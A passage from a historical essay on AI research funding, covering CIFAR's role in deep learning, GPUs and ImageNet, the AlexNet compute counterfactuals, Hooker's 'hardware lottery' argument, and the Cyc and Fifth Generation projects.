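In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio showed that networks of these units could do as well without the separate training when they had plenty of labelled examples. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 did not use it. In a 2015 review in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the separate training had turned out to be "only needed for small data sets". Learning from unlabelled data first has since returned in chatbots, which begin by learning to predict the next word in huge collections of text. But backpropagation trains all their layers at once, without restricted Boltzmann machines.

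CIFAR funded a group of people to pursue a broad aim, so they were free to drop deep belief networks when they found something better. If it had funded a project to develop that method, it would have paid for something nearly obsolete by the end of the grant. The other half of the proposal, to find out how the brain learns, remains unfulfilled.

### Did CIFAR make the difference?

CIFAR's own accounts give it a large role. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, writes that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio "came together at CIFAR in 2004" and that their work together led to deep learning. They had already known one another for years. Hinton and LeCun reviewed a book together in 1988, and LeCun and Bengio worked together on the cheque reader at Bell Labs. CIFAR's timeline of its history also includes Google's use of convolutional networks in Street View, although LeCun had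 developed these networks about 15 years before the programme began.

The funding behind the 2006 breakthrough is also hard to trace to CIFAR. Hinton had worked at the Gatsby unit on the shortcut that made restricted Boltzmann machines practical, and he published it in 2002. The acknowledgements in the first 2006 paper credit support from Canada's science research council, the Gatsby Foundation and two equipment funds, and mention CIFAR only because Hinton was a fellow.

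The participants think the programme mattered a great deal. Farrow quotes Hinton as saying in 2014 that it was "crucial" because it put the best people in contact. Hugo Larochelle, a co-author of Bengio's 2006 paper, calls CIFAR "the glue for my favorite network of leading researchers in AI". These people know better than anyone whom they talked to and what they learned. But CIFAR had funded them, and both remarks appear in CIFAR's publicity. Scientists who want governments to keep supporting basic research also have a reason to praise a funder that has supported it.

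The timing of Bengio's paper is better evidence. He presented it at a conference in December 2006, but the submission deadline was in June, a month before Hinton's first paper appeared in print, so his group must have heard about the method early. CIFAR had held workshops in December 2005 and April 2006 on energy-based learning, the family of methods that includes restricted Boltzmann machines. Bengio might have received a draft from Hinton without the workshops, but regular meetings make such exchanges much more likely.

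ISED warns that outcomes are hard to attribute to CIFAR, because its researchers do most of their work with funding from other sources. The programme probably helped results spread faster among its members and drew students into the field. Hinton would probably have continued without it, since he had a chair and a laboratory and had already held a minority view for thirty years.

### Deep learning in Switzerland

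Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, at a small AI institute in Lugano, made comparable progress without CIFAR. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter, his former student, published long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech. Its central unit stores a value *c* and adds to it at each step:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here *g* is the new information and *i* is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it to store. The old value carries over with a weight of exactly 1, so an error signal can pass back through hundreds of steps without shrinking. Alex Graves, another of Schmidhuber's students, used these networks to win handwriting contests in 2009.

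The group also undermined the case for training layers separately. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and three colleagues, including Schmidhuber, trained a network with five hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics chip, using slightly distorted copies of the training digits as extra examples. It misread 0.35% of the test digits. In 2011 Cireşan's convolutional networks won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. They identified 99.46% of the signs correctly, against an average of 98.84% for people and 98.31% for a team from LeCun's laboratory.

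Schmidhuber has long complained that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio take too much credit. After their 2015 review, he published a critique listing work they had left out. One example was Alexey Ivakhnenko's work in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s, training networks with several layers one layer at a time. Another was Schmidhuber's own 1991 network, a stack in which each level learned to predict its input and passed up only what it had failed to predict. LeCun has replied that Schmidhuber claims credit he doesn't deserve.

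Schmidhuber has a good case for priority on training layers separately, because the idea was clearly in print long before 2006. However, his method dealt with sequences and worked quite differently from restricted Boltzmann machines, and Hinton's papers did far more to persuade other researchers to try deep networks. CIFAR's network of members and students may be part of the reason.

Deep learning probably did not depend on CIFAR. By 2011 a separate Swiss group had beaten people at a visual task with convolutional networks and backpropagation, both of which were more than 20 years old. Without the Canadian programme, the rest of the field might have taken a few years longer to notice. The two groups also had ties. Graves moved to Toronto to work with Hinton, and CIFAR now lists their 2013 paper on speech recognition, which used long short-term memory, among the programme's selected papers.

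## Graphics chips, large datasets and the hardware lottery

The Swiss group ran its neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which chip makers had designed for video games. A game must calculate the colours of about a million pixels many times a second, and the calculation for one pixel rarely depends on the result for another. A GPU therefore has hundreds or thousands of simple units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once.

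Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. In a digit reader that takes pictures of 784 dots and has 128 units in its first layer, that layer requires 100,352 multiplications per picture, all of which can be done at the same time. Running a hundred pictures through the layer together means multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices. The backward sweep of backpropagation is mostly matrix multiplication too.

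An ordinary processor (CPU) suits programs in which each step may depend on the last. A payroll program, for example, checks whether someone worked overtime before deciding which sum to do next. CPU makers devoted much of the chip to running such steps quickly, which left room for only a few arithmetic units. The weights of a large network also didn't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, so a CPU kept fetching them from the main memory and often had to wait. GPUs had far more arithmetic units and could fetch data several times faster.

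Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung in Seoul published one of the first neural networks run on a GPU in 2004. It detected text in pictures and ran about 20 times faster than on a CPU. In 2006 three Microsoft researchers used a GPU to speed up convolutional networks for reading documents by a factor of three to four. Both groups had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia, a GPU maker, released CUDA, which let people program its chips in something close to an ordinary programming language. In 2009 a Stanford group under Andrew Ng reported training deep belief networks up to 70 times faster than on a CPU. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

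Such comparisons can overstate the advantage of GPUs, because researchers often put less effort into the CPU version. In 2010 Intel engineers carefully tuned 14 calculations for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sells CPUs, so it had a reason to look for a small gap, but the GPU's advantage clearly depended on the programming as well as the chip.

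### Speech came first

Two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, used GPUs to train deep networks for speech. Speech recognition programs cut a recording into slices a hundredth of a second apart, identify which speech sound each slice belongs to, and assemble the sounds into words. The students used a deep network for the second step. In 2009, on a standard collection of recorded sentences, the network got 23.0% of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

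That was a small gain on a small test, but the gains were larger on harder material. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older kind of model needed about 2,000 hours of training recordings to reach 18.6%, while the deep network used 309. Google reported an error rate of 12.3% on spoken searches and messages, compared with 16.0% for an older model trained on more speech.

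Microsoft and Google had good evidence for deep learning from speech recognition before the ImageNet contest of 2012. Speech researchers already had suitable recordings and contests with agreed scoring methods. Researchers who worked on photographs also had agreed scoring methods, but their collections were far too small to train a large network.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out to collect photographs of most things that English has nouns for. As *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes, her group took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. For each category, the group queried several image search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

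Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so the group paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check every candidate. Several people voted on each picture, and a program worked out how many votes each category needed, since more people can recognise a cat than a Burmese cat. In a sample of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures that passed were correct. By 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had sorted through more than 160 million candidates.

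ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures when Deng and colleagues described it, and later grew to 14 million. Its annual contest began in 2010 with 1,000 of its categories. The contest had 1,461,406 pictures, compared with 19,737 in PASCAL, the leading contest before it (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers kept the answers for the test pictures secret. Each program gave five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

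Li's group didn't build ImageNet for neural networks. Their first experiments recognised objects by finding the most similar pictures in the collection. Li has said that her applications for federal grants to build it failed, and in 2009 the main computer vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster rather than a talk. Paying for ImageNet in 2007 would have been one of the best ways to hasten the return of neural networks, but a programme for funding neural networks would probably not have considered it.

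### The 2012 network

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the contest in 2012 with a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as the LeNet-5 network that read cheques in the 1990s. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures, going through the full set about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming chips that cost around $500 each. The network didn't fit in one chip's memory, so they split it across both.

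| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, a single copy | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five copies | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, seven copies, two of which also learned from other ImageNet pictures | 15.3% |

The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, combined several sets of hand-designed features. The fairest comparison is between its 26.2% error rate and AlexNet's 16.4%, because that version of AlexNet used only the contest's own training pictures. Even a single copy of the network won easily. The gap was nearly 1,000 pictures in 10,000, compared with 15 in 10,000 on handwritten digits in 1998. Almost every serious entrant soon switched to neural networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2015 as 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

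AlexNet also depended on methods that LeCun did not have in the 1990s. Its units passed on a positive sum unchanged, which made training about six times faster in a test on a smaller network. To stop the network from memorising its examples, the team used a new method called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network is trained on a picture. This trains each unit to be useful without depending on particular other units. The team also cropped and mirrored the pictures at random, which gave some 2,000 variants of each, but without dropout the network still memorised too much.

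### Hooker's argument

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google Brain, says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. On her account, most of the necessary methods existed by 1989, but the field took decades to accept them, largely because CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication. Custom chips for neural networks cost too much to develop for so few buyers. Later, the GPUs that millions of people bought to play games happened to suit neural networks.

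Her most striking comparison begins with a Google project of 2012, in which a network running on 16,000 CPU cores learned to detect cats from stills of YouTube videos. A year later, Hooker writes, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The 2013 paper describes three machines with four GPUs each, so the right number is probably twelve, which is still far less hardware than Google used. But the comparison also shows that CPUs could do the job for someone with Google's budget, so GPUs lowered the cost of large networks rather than making them possible for the first time.

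Hooker extends the argument to software. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logic and rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. By Hooker's account, the first convenient tool was a 1992 neural network add-on for MATLAB, a program for numerical work, and a better range of software followed in the 2000s with Lush and Torch.

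This is the weaker half of her case. LeCun and Léon Bottou developed Lush ("Lisp Universal Shell") from a simulator they had begun in the late 1980s, and its users wrote their networks in a dialect of LISP. The language was a nuisance, but a determined student could overcome it in a few months. The language's social effect may have mattered more, since a student who had spent two years mastering LISP had a reason to choose a thesis that used it.

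Hooker's dates for backpropagation also need correcting. She says researchers invented it in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Her source for 1963 appears to be a paper by Karl Steinbuch and a colleague on "learning matrices", a kind of memory that does not pass errors back through layers. Historians more often trace backpropagation to work by Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, which used similar mathematics to control rockets and aircraft. The later dates should be 1970, for Seppo Linnainmaa's thesis, and 1986, for the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

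Hooker counts four decades between backpropagation and its first useful hardware, but less than 20 years passed between 1986 and the first neural networks on GPUs. She also wrongly lists the Ring Array Processor, built in Berkeley around 1990, among machines that favoured logic programming. Its designers built it to train neural networks for speech. The Connection Machine, also on her list, was used to train the neural network NETtalk in 1987. Some parallel hardware for neural networks therefore existed in those years, though few people could use it.

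Contrary to Hooker's claim, it was possible to train networks with several layers on a CPU. LeCun did so with LeNet-5, and Hinton did so with his deep belief network in 2006. CPUs instead limited the size of the network and the dataset.

### Training AlexNet in 1985, 1995 and 2005

A rough calculation shows how tight that limit was. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the computation behind AlexNet by counting its operations. One picture takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. That makes 1.5 billion operations, and the backward sweep takes about twice as many again, so the total is 4.5 billion. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes,

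$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 90 \times 4.5\times10^{9} \approx 5\times10^{17}$$

A second estimate, based on the speed of the two chips and the length of the training, gives the same figure. OpenAI expects such estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

The fastest computer of 1985, the Cray-2, could in theory do 1.9 billion operations a second. TOP500 (1995), a ranking of supercomputers, puts Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel in Japan first, with 170 billion on a standard test, and TOP500 (2005) puts IBM's Blue Gene/L first, with 280.6 trillion. Dividing 5 × 10¹⁷ operations by these speeds gives the shortest time each machine could take. Real programs run slower, and OpenAI assumes that training on CPUs achieves 17% of theoretical speed.

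| | Cray-2, 1985 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, 1995 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | 8.3 years | 34 days | 30 minutes |
| Time at 17% of theoretical speed | 49 years | 144 days | 2.2 hours |
| Cost of the machine time | $25 million to $147 million | $1.9 million to $7.9 million | $1,100 to $5,100 |

The costs are only illustrative. They are based on assumed prices of $15 million for the Cray-2, which is what its predecessor cost, and $100 million for each later machine, spread over five years. They exclude electricity and staff.

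In practice, Blue Gene/L could not have finished training AlexNet in 30 minutes, or even in 2.2 hours. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 pictures, about 840,000 times. Blue Gene/L had 131,072 slow processors, so 1,024 of them would have had to share each picture and then exchange results with all the others more than 100 times a second. A more realistic plan would have used 1,024 processors, less than a hundredth of the machine, for about 12 days, and would still have cost around $5,000.

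Nobody gets a new kind of network right on the first attempt, so a fair test of the counterfactual should allow for, say, 100 training runs. In 1985, a single run would have taken longer than the computer's working life. In 1995, 100 runs would have occupied the world's fastest computer for at least nine years. In 2005, they would have cost about $500,000, roughly what CIFAR gave its whole group of researchers each year.

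Companies already had the money and processors for as much computation as AlexNet used, and were using them for other kinds of machine learning. The research group Epoch AI lists two Google language models from 2007 that used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, both more than AlexNet. Google built them mainly by counting which words follow which in huge collections of text, which is easier to divide among machines than training a neural network.

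By this estimate, AlexNet would have been impossible to train on the hardware of 1985 and extremely expensive to train in 1995. A rich laboratory could have trained it by about 2005, and GPUs made it feasible for two students a few years later.

### Where the pictures would have come from

Neural networks needed large datasets as well as computing power. A network with 60 million weights quickly memorises a dataset as small as PASCAL, as Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* points out, so training one without a million labelled pictures would have wasted computing time.

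Someone could have collected 1.2 million correctly labelled pictures in 2005. Google had offered image search since 2001, and Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had opened in 2004. If one search result in ten is right, the collection would require 12 million candidates. At two a second, the fastest a person can check, checking each candidate three times would take about 5,000 hours, or $50,000 at $10 an hour. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, opened that November. The pictures would probably have been varied enough, though less varied than in 2009, when Flickr alone had more than 3 billion photographs.

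In 1995 the web was tiny and few people owned a digital camera, so a laboratory would have had to scan 1.2 million prints or slides from photo archives. At one a minute, this would have taken one person ten years. Uncompressed, at the size AlexNet used, the pictures would have filled about 240 gigabytes, when a typical home computer's disk held around one. In 1985 they would have filled 12,000 of the 20-megabyte disks in personal computers. A government could have managed the project in 1995, but it is hard to imagine a funder agreeing to it, because no method available that year was known to improve much with a million pictures.

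Speech recognition is a better candidate for an earlier success. The recordings that Mohamed and Dahl used in 2009 had been available since about 1990 and contain roughly 1.1 million slices of audio for training. Training a network with ten million weights on them for a hundred passes takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. The fastest machine of 1995 could have done this in half a day at best, or in two days at 17% of its theoretical speed. Speech researchers of the time did use neural networks, usually with one hidden layer, and got respectable results. They had the data, and a well-funded laboratory could have obtained the computing power, but they did not know how to train several layers or that it would be worth doing.

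### Would more grants have helped?

If hardware was the limit, larger grants for neural networks in 1990 would have changed little, because researchers would still have had to wait for chips that the games industry was going to pay for anyway. OpenAI's figures partly support this view. From 1959 to 2012, the computation used in well-known results doubled about every two years, in line with the general improvement of computers. The booms and busts in AI funding made little difference to that rate.

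The other conclusion is that better training methods were also missing, and that researchers could have found them through theory and small experiments. In that case, more grants would have brought the revival sooner. The best evidence is how simple the missing methods were. Choosing starting weights of the right size takes a page of algebra, and dropout takes a few lines of code. A student could have tested rectified linear units, which pass on their summed input only when it is positive, on an ordinary workstation in 1990, and Fukushima had already used them in the 1970s.

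Several studies have tried to separate progress in methods from progress in hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train newer networks to AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations in each pass. Over the same seven years, chips improving at their traditional rate would have made computing only about 11 times cheaper.

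The figure of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the figure to 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size varied as the newer networks trained, which often improved their results by a factor of two to four.

A 2013 review by Katja Grace found a similar pattern in other fields, including chess, Go and physics simulations. It estimated that better methods had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. According to the head of a company that sells such products, software for one large class of planning problems became about 500,000 times faster in roughly 20 years, while hardware became about 1,500 times faster.

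With the methods of 2019, the shortest time for AlexNet's task would fall from 34 days to about 19 hours on the 1995 machine, and would be a little over two months on the Cray-2. So even in 1985, hardware would not strictly have ruled out a network of this quality if the network's designers had known what researchers knew in 2019.

Researchers found many of the later improvements by training thousands of networks on GPUs and keeping what worked, so nobody in the 1990s could have known about them. Some, such as the design of very deep networks, solve problems that appear only in networks too large to train in the 1990s. Cheap computing therefore produced a good part of the progress that Hernandez and Brown credit to methods. Their measurements also start in 2012, so they provide little evidence of what a grant could have achieved in 1990.

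Hernandez and Brown report that the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018, far more than chips improved, because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. More efficient methods multiplied the effect of that computation by about 25, so the leading systems of those years owed much more to the increase in computing power.

The pessimistic conclusion is mostly right about useful products in the 1970s and 1980s, when more money would not have produced a network that recognised photographs. It is wrong about the years from roughly 1995 to 2010. Better starting weights and units could have come a decade earlier, making deep networks possible for speech by about 2000 and for photographs by about 2007. These dates are guesses, but they imply that a larger investment in methods and datasets might have saved five to ten years. It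 would have required only modest funding for a few more students, some time on large computers and someone like Li to collect the data.

### Ideas that do not fit today's chips

Other ideas may be losing the hardware lottery now, as neural networks once did. Hooker's main example is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced in its best-known form in 2017. Convolutional networks are good at detecting a nose and a mouth in a picture, but they keep only a rough record of how the two are arranged. A capsule is a small group of units that describes a part, including its position and angle. Each capsule predicts what the whole object should look like, and capsules whose predictions agree send their signals to the same capsule in the next layer.

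Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, tried to run capsule networks efficiently and described the difficulties in 2019. Capsules need many small multiplications of an unusual shape, with repeated rounds of comparison between them. According to Hooker's summary of their work, these operations run reasonably well on CPUs, but performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. The software for those chips relies on operations that experts have tuned by hand, and nobody had tuned the ones that capsules need.

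Capsule networks have not caught on, possibly because they are a good idea on the wrong hardware. They may instead be a mediocre idea, since they did well on digits but had not shown an advantage on large collections of photographs. Slow experiments make it hard to find out which explanation is right. Hinton's backing is weak evidence for them, because he had also been sure of Boltzmann machines.

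Software makes it harder to try an idea on different chips. In 2023 Fraser Mince, Hooker and three colleagues took functions from the most popular tools for building neural networks and tried to run them on other hardware. Some tools lost more than 40% of their key functions, and many functions that still worked became much slower. A researcher whose method runs badly on a GPU therefore can't simply switch to another chip.

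Recent papers apply Hooker's term to the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer "the ultimate winner of the GPU era" because it turns all its work into matrix multiplication. The paper does not test this claim, and it promotes a rival design, but a comparison with long short-term memory, Schmidhuber and Hochreiter's network for sequences, makes the claim plausible. That network must finish processing one word before starting the next, which leaves most of a GPU idle. A transformer can learn from all the words of a passage at once, an advantage that would disappear on a machine that did one thing at a time.

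*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which starts with a garbled passage and improves all of it over several rounds. This example is less convincing, because text diffusion also consists largely of matrix multiplication, and in 2025 companies released fast text-diffusion models that ran on ordinary GPUs. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) accepts that hardware will always steer research and proposes steering it deliberately by designing methods and chips together. Its preferred chips, which would compute directly with the physical behaviour of circuits, could create another hardware lottery by favouring the methods that suit them.

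Two Google DeepMind researchers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, mostly side with Hooker in a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, but they first set out the case against her. That case draws on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the long run. On this view, deep learning won fairly, because the ability to use cheap, plentiful hardware is a real merit in a method.

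That is a good answer to the question of which method to use today, but it is less helpful to a funder, who wants to know which method would be best if the hardware changed. Neural networks went from being the worse choice for most purposes in 1985 to the better one in 2012, and graphics chips explain much of that change.

Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would succeed on different hardware. This makes her argument easy to abuse, because supporters of any failed idea can blame the chips. They should at least be able to name the operation that runs slowly and show that their method does well on small problems, where speed matters less. Supporters of neural networks could do both in the 1990s. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so few funders could build one for an unproven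 method. Paying a good programmer for a year to make the method run faster on existing chips would cost far less, and for an idea like capsule networks it might show whether the hardware was the problem.

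## AI programmes that were backed for years and did not prevail

Patient backers have also funded AI programmes that did not prevail. Cyc, a hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, has had funding since 1984. Japan's government spent ten years on its Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logical reasoning. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta to build AI from a theory of the brain.

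| | Cyc | Fifth Generation | Numenta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | People write common sense into a computer as logic | Parallel computers run logic programs | Machines learn the way the brain's cortex seems to |
| Backers | Business consortium, then US agencies and companies | Japan's trade ministry | Hawkins and private investors |
| Cost | About $200 million | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | No published total |
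| Period | From 1984 | 1982–1992 | From 2005 |
| Outcome | A small business in specialised software | Working prototypes without a market | A niche product, then a change of direction |

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc because of the limits of an earlier program of his, AM. In 1976, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he gave AM 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers and some well-known conjectures, then produced little but trivia unless Lenat added more rules. He decided that a program can learn only a little beyond the knowledge it already contains, so people would have to supply a large body of common sense first.

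In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the everyday facts he wanted the program to have. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, you get two lumps of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books leave such facts out because every reader knows them. Lenat expected that once people had typed in about a million of them, Cyc could begin to learn the rest, partly by reading.

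Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In *CYC*, the philosopher Copeland puts the initial budget at $50 million.

Cyc stores each fact as a short logical statement. `(isa Rex Dog)` means that Rex is a dog, and `(genls Dog Mammal)` means that all dogs are mammals. Events are harder. `(gives John Mary Book1)` leaves no room for the date or the place, so Cyc's engineers give the event a name of its own and attach details to it. With simplified labels, that looks like this:

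```
(isa Giving1 GivingEvent)
(giver Giving1 John)
(receiver Giving1 Mary)
(objectGiven Giving1 Book1)
```

Each statement belongs to one or more contexts and is true only by default. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is false during heart surgery, which therefore needs its own context.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing with the help of an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other. A simplified version, with invented names, needs two rules:

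1. If two people sat next to each other at work, they know each other.
2. If someone had secret news about a company, and a person they know bought its shares before the news came out, the purchase is suspicious.

When a user asks for suspicious purchases, Cyc works backwards from the second rule. Company records show that Ann had the news and that Bob bought the shares. No record shows that Ann knows Bob, so Cyc searches for a rule that would establish it. It finds the first rule, and the chart provides the seating information that rule needs. A person can check every step of this reasoning.

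The search gets slow when there are many rules. If ten rules could apply at each step, a six-step chain has a million possible paths. Lenat's team therefore wrote special-purpose modules for common kinds of question, eventually more than 1,100. The general module, which could in principle handle anything, was so slow that they turned it off in 2010.

Customers mostly used Cyc to find and combine information. US intelligence analysts had a terrorism database with more than 200,000 statements. At the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, Cyc turned researchers' questions about heart patients into database queries. Lenat later said that 95% of the statements Cyc used for the clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. That is some evidence that general knowledge carries over from one job to another. A comparison with an ordinary database tool built for the same job would have been a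 better test.

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reports that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Ernest Davis works on common-sense reasoning himself, so he is not a rival who wanted Cyc to fail. He found that researchers who needed a store of everyday knowledge used almost any other source, including Wikipedia. He also pointed out that customers had paid for Cyc for 30 years and so must have been reasonably satisfied.

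Cyc also missed its own goal of learning by reading on a large scale. In 2023, Lenat wrote that people still checked every new statement by hand. In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

Neural networks later became good at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, which Lenat had thought would require knowledge like Cyc's. In one of his examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle such questions. In 2019, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and then on thousands of similar puzzles, got about 90% of a standard set right.

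### What Cyc's funders could have seen

A funder who compared Cyc and neural networks 20 years after each began would have preferred Cyc. Cyc reached that point in 2004. Neural networks reached it in 1977, counting from Rosenblatt's proposal, and had almost no customers and few grants at the time.

Lenat's theory implied that adding knowledge to Cyc would get easier as its store grew. In 1995 he reported about a million statements from a hundred person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. By 2002 Cyc had cost about $60 million, enough for roughly 600 person-years at $100,000 each, and it held about 1.5 million statements, or only 2,500 per person-year. The comparison is rough, because some of the staff were working for clients and Lenat's hundred person-years may not have included everyone. He also considered the number of statements a poor measure. Still, there is no sign in these figures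 that the work was speeding up. Dignity Memorial's obituary, *Douglas Lenat*, gives final totals of more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years, or about 12,500 rules per person-year, only slightly above the 1995 rate.

Estimates of the work required also kept growing. In 1986 Lenat estimated that even approaching success would take 350 person-years. In *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997, WIRED asked him why the number of rules he thought necessary had risen from one million to two million and then four million. He replied that his team had "drastically underestimated" how ambiguous people are, and that 20 to 40 million more things had to be added over the next decade.

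In the 1990s, Copeland found problems in Cyc's foundations. Cyc recorded causes by labelling if-then statements "causal". In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is true. Suppose Freddie's fork has squashed a french fry. The statement "If Dan's foot came down on the french fry, it squashed" is then also true, and since a foot can squash a french fry, Cyc could wrongly label Dan's foot as the cause. Copeland predicted that such mistakes would do more damage as Cyc's knowledge base grew. Engineers can often work around a philosophical flaw, so this was a weaker warning than Cyc's slow progress.

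Neural network researchers in 1977 had a much clearer problem, how to train hidden units, and success would have been obvious because a network either learned exclusive-or or didn't. Cyc had no such test because, as Davis points out, it wasn't built for any particular task, so outsiders did not know which problems would be a fair trial. If it failed on one, Lenat could always say it needed more knowledge.

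### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to make the country a leader in computing. It ran the project through a new institute, ICOT, with engineers on loan from Japanese computer makers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That is about $42 million a year, roughly a hundred times what CIFAR later gave Hinton's programme.

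Symbolic AI was then at the height of its prestige, and ICOT committed itself to one branch of it, logic programming. In a logic program, people write down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof. For example:

```
grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)
```

In logic programming, a computer told that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent without the programmer specifying the steps. Different processors can also explore different parts of a proof at the same time. Robert Kowalski, in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, welcomed ICOT's choice of logic programming for Japan's Fifth Generation project partly for this reason. He had helped to found the field, so he was hardly neutral, but the argument was sound.

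ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the result as machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system and a new language called KL1. The hardware reached about 150 million logical steps a second, within the planned range. ICOT also reports that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. This shows that the parallel design worked, but a customer would have wanted a comparison with the best ordinary computer at the same price.

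To make KL1 fast, its designers gave up automatic search, which was part of what made logic programming attractive. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. KL1 commits to a rule once its opening conditions hold, so programmers who needed to explore alternatives had to write that search themselves.

Expert evaluations of the project in 1992 were more favourable than its commercial results. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for "enormous gains" from parallel processing. Wolfgang Bibel, who worked on automated reasoning, was judging the technical results, and by that standard the project did well. But its applications, such as a program for legal reasoning, remained demonstrations, and the computer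 makers lost interest in a language that few of their customers used. Ordinary processors had also become much faster and cheaper during those ten years. The wider field got more lasting value from the project's ideas than from its machines. The National Research Council credits logic programming in general with practical uses in databases and optimisation.

### The cost of concentrating

ICOT divided the project into three stages and planned each in detail at the end of the previous one. The ministry could therefore have changed course between stages, but the project kept to logic programming throughout. The languages, operating system and processors all depended on it, and abandoning it would have meant discarding most of the work.

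The ministry's decision also moved money in other countries towards the same technologies. Besides MCC, the United States started a large military computing programme, and Britain started the Alvey programme. The effect was similar to the herding Banerjee describes, although these governments acted out of fear of a competitor as well as trust in its judgement.

In 1987, halfway through Japan's Fifth Generation project, logic programming had a clean theory, working software and a generous sponsor. Neural networks had little more than backpropagation and a few promising demonstrations, so a cautious official would reasonably have kept funding logic programming.

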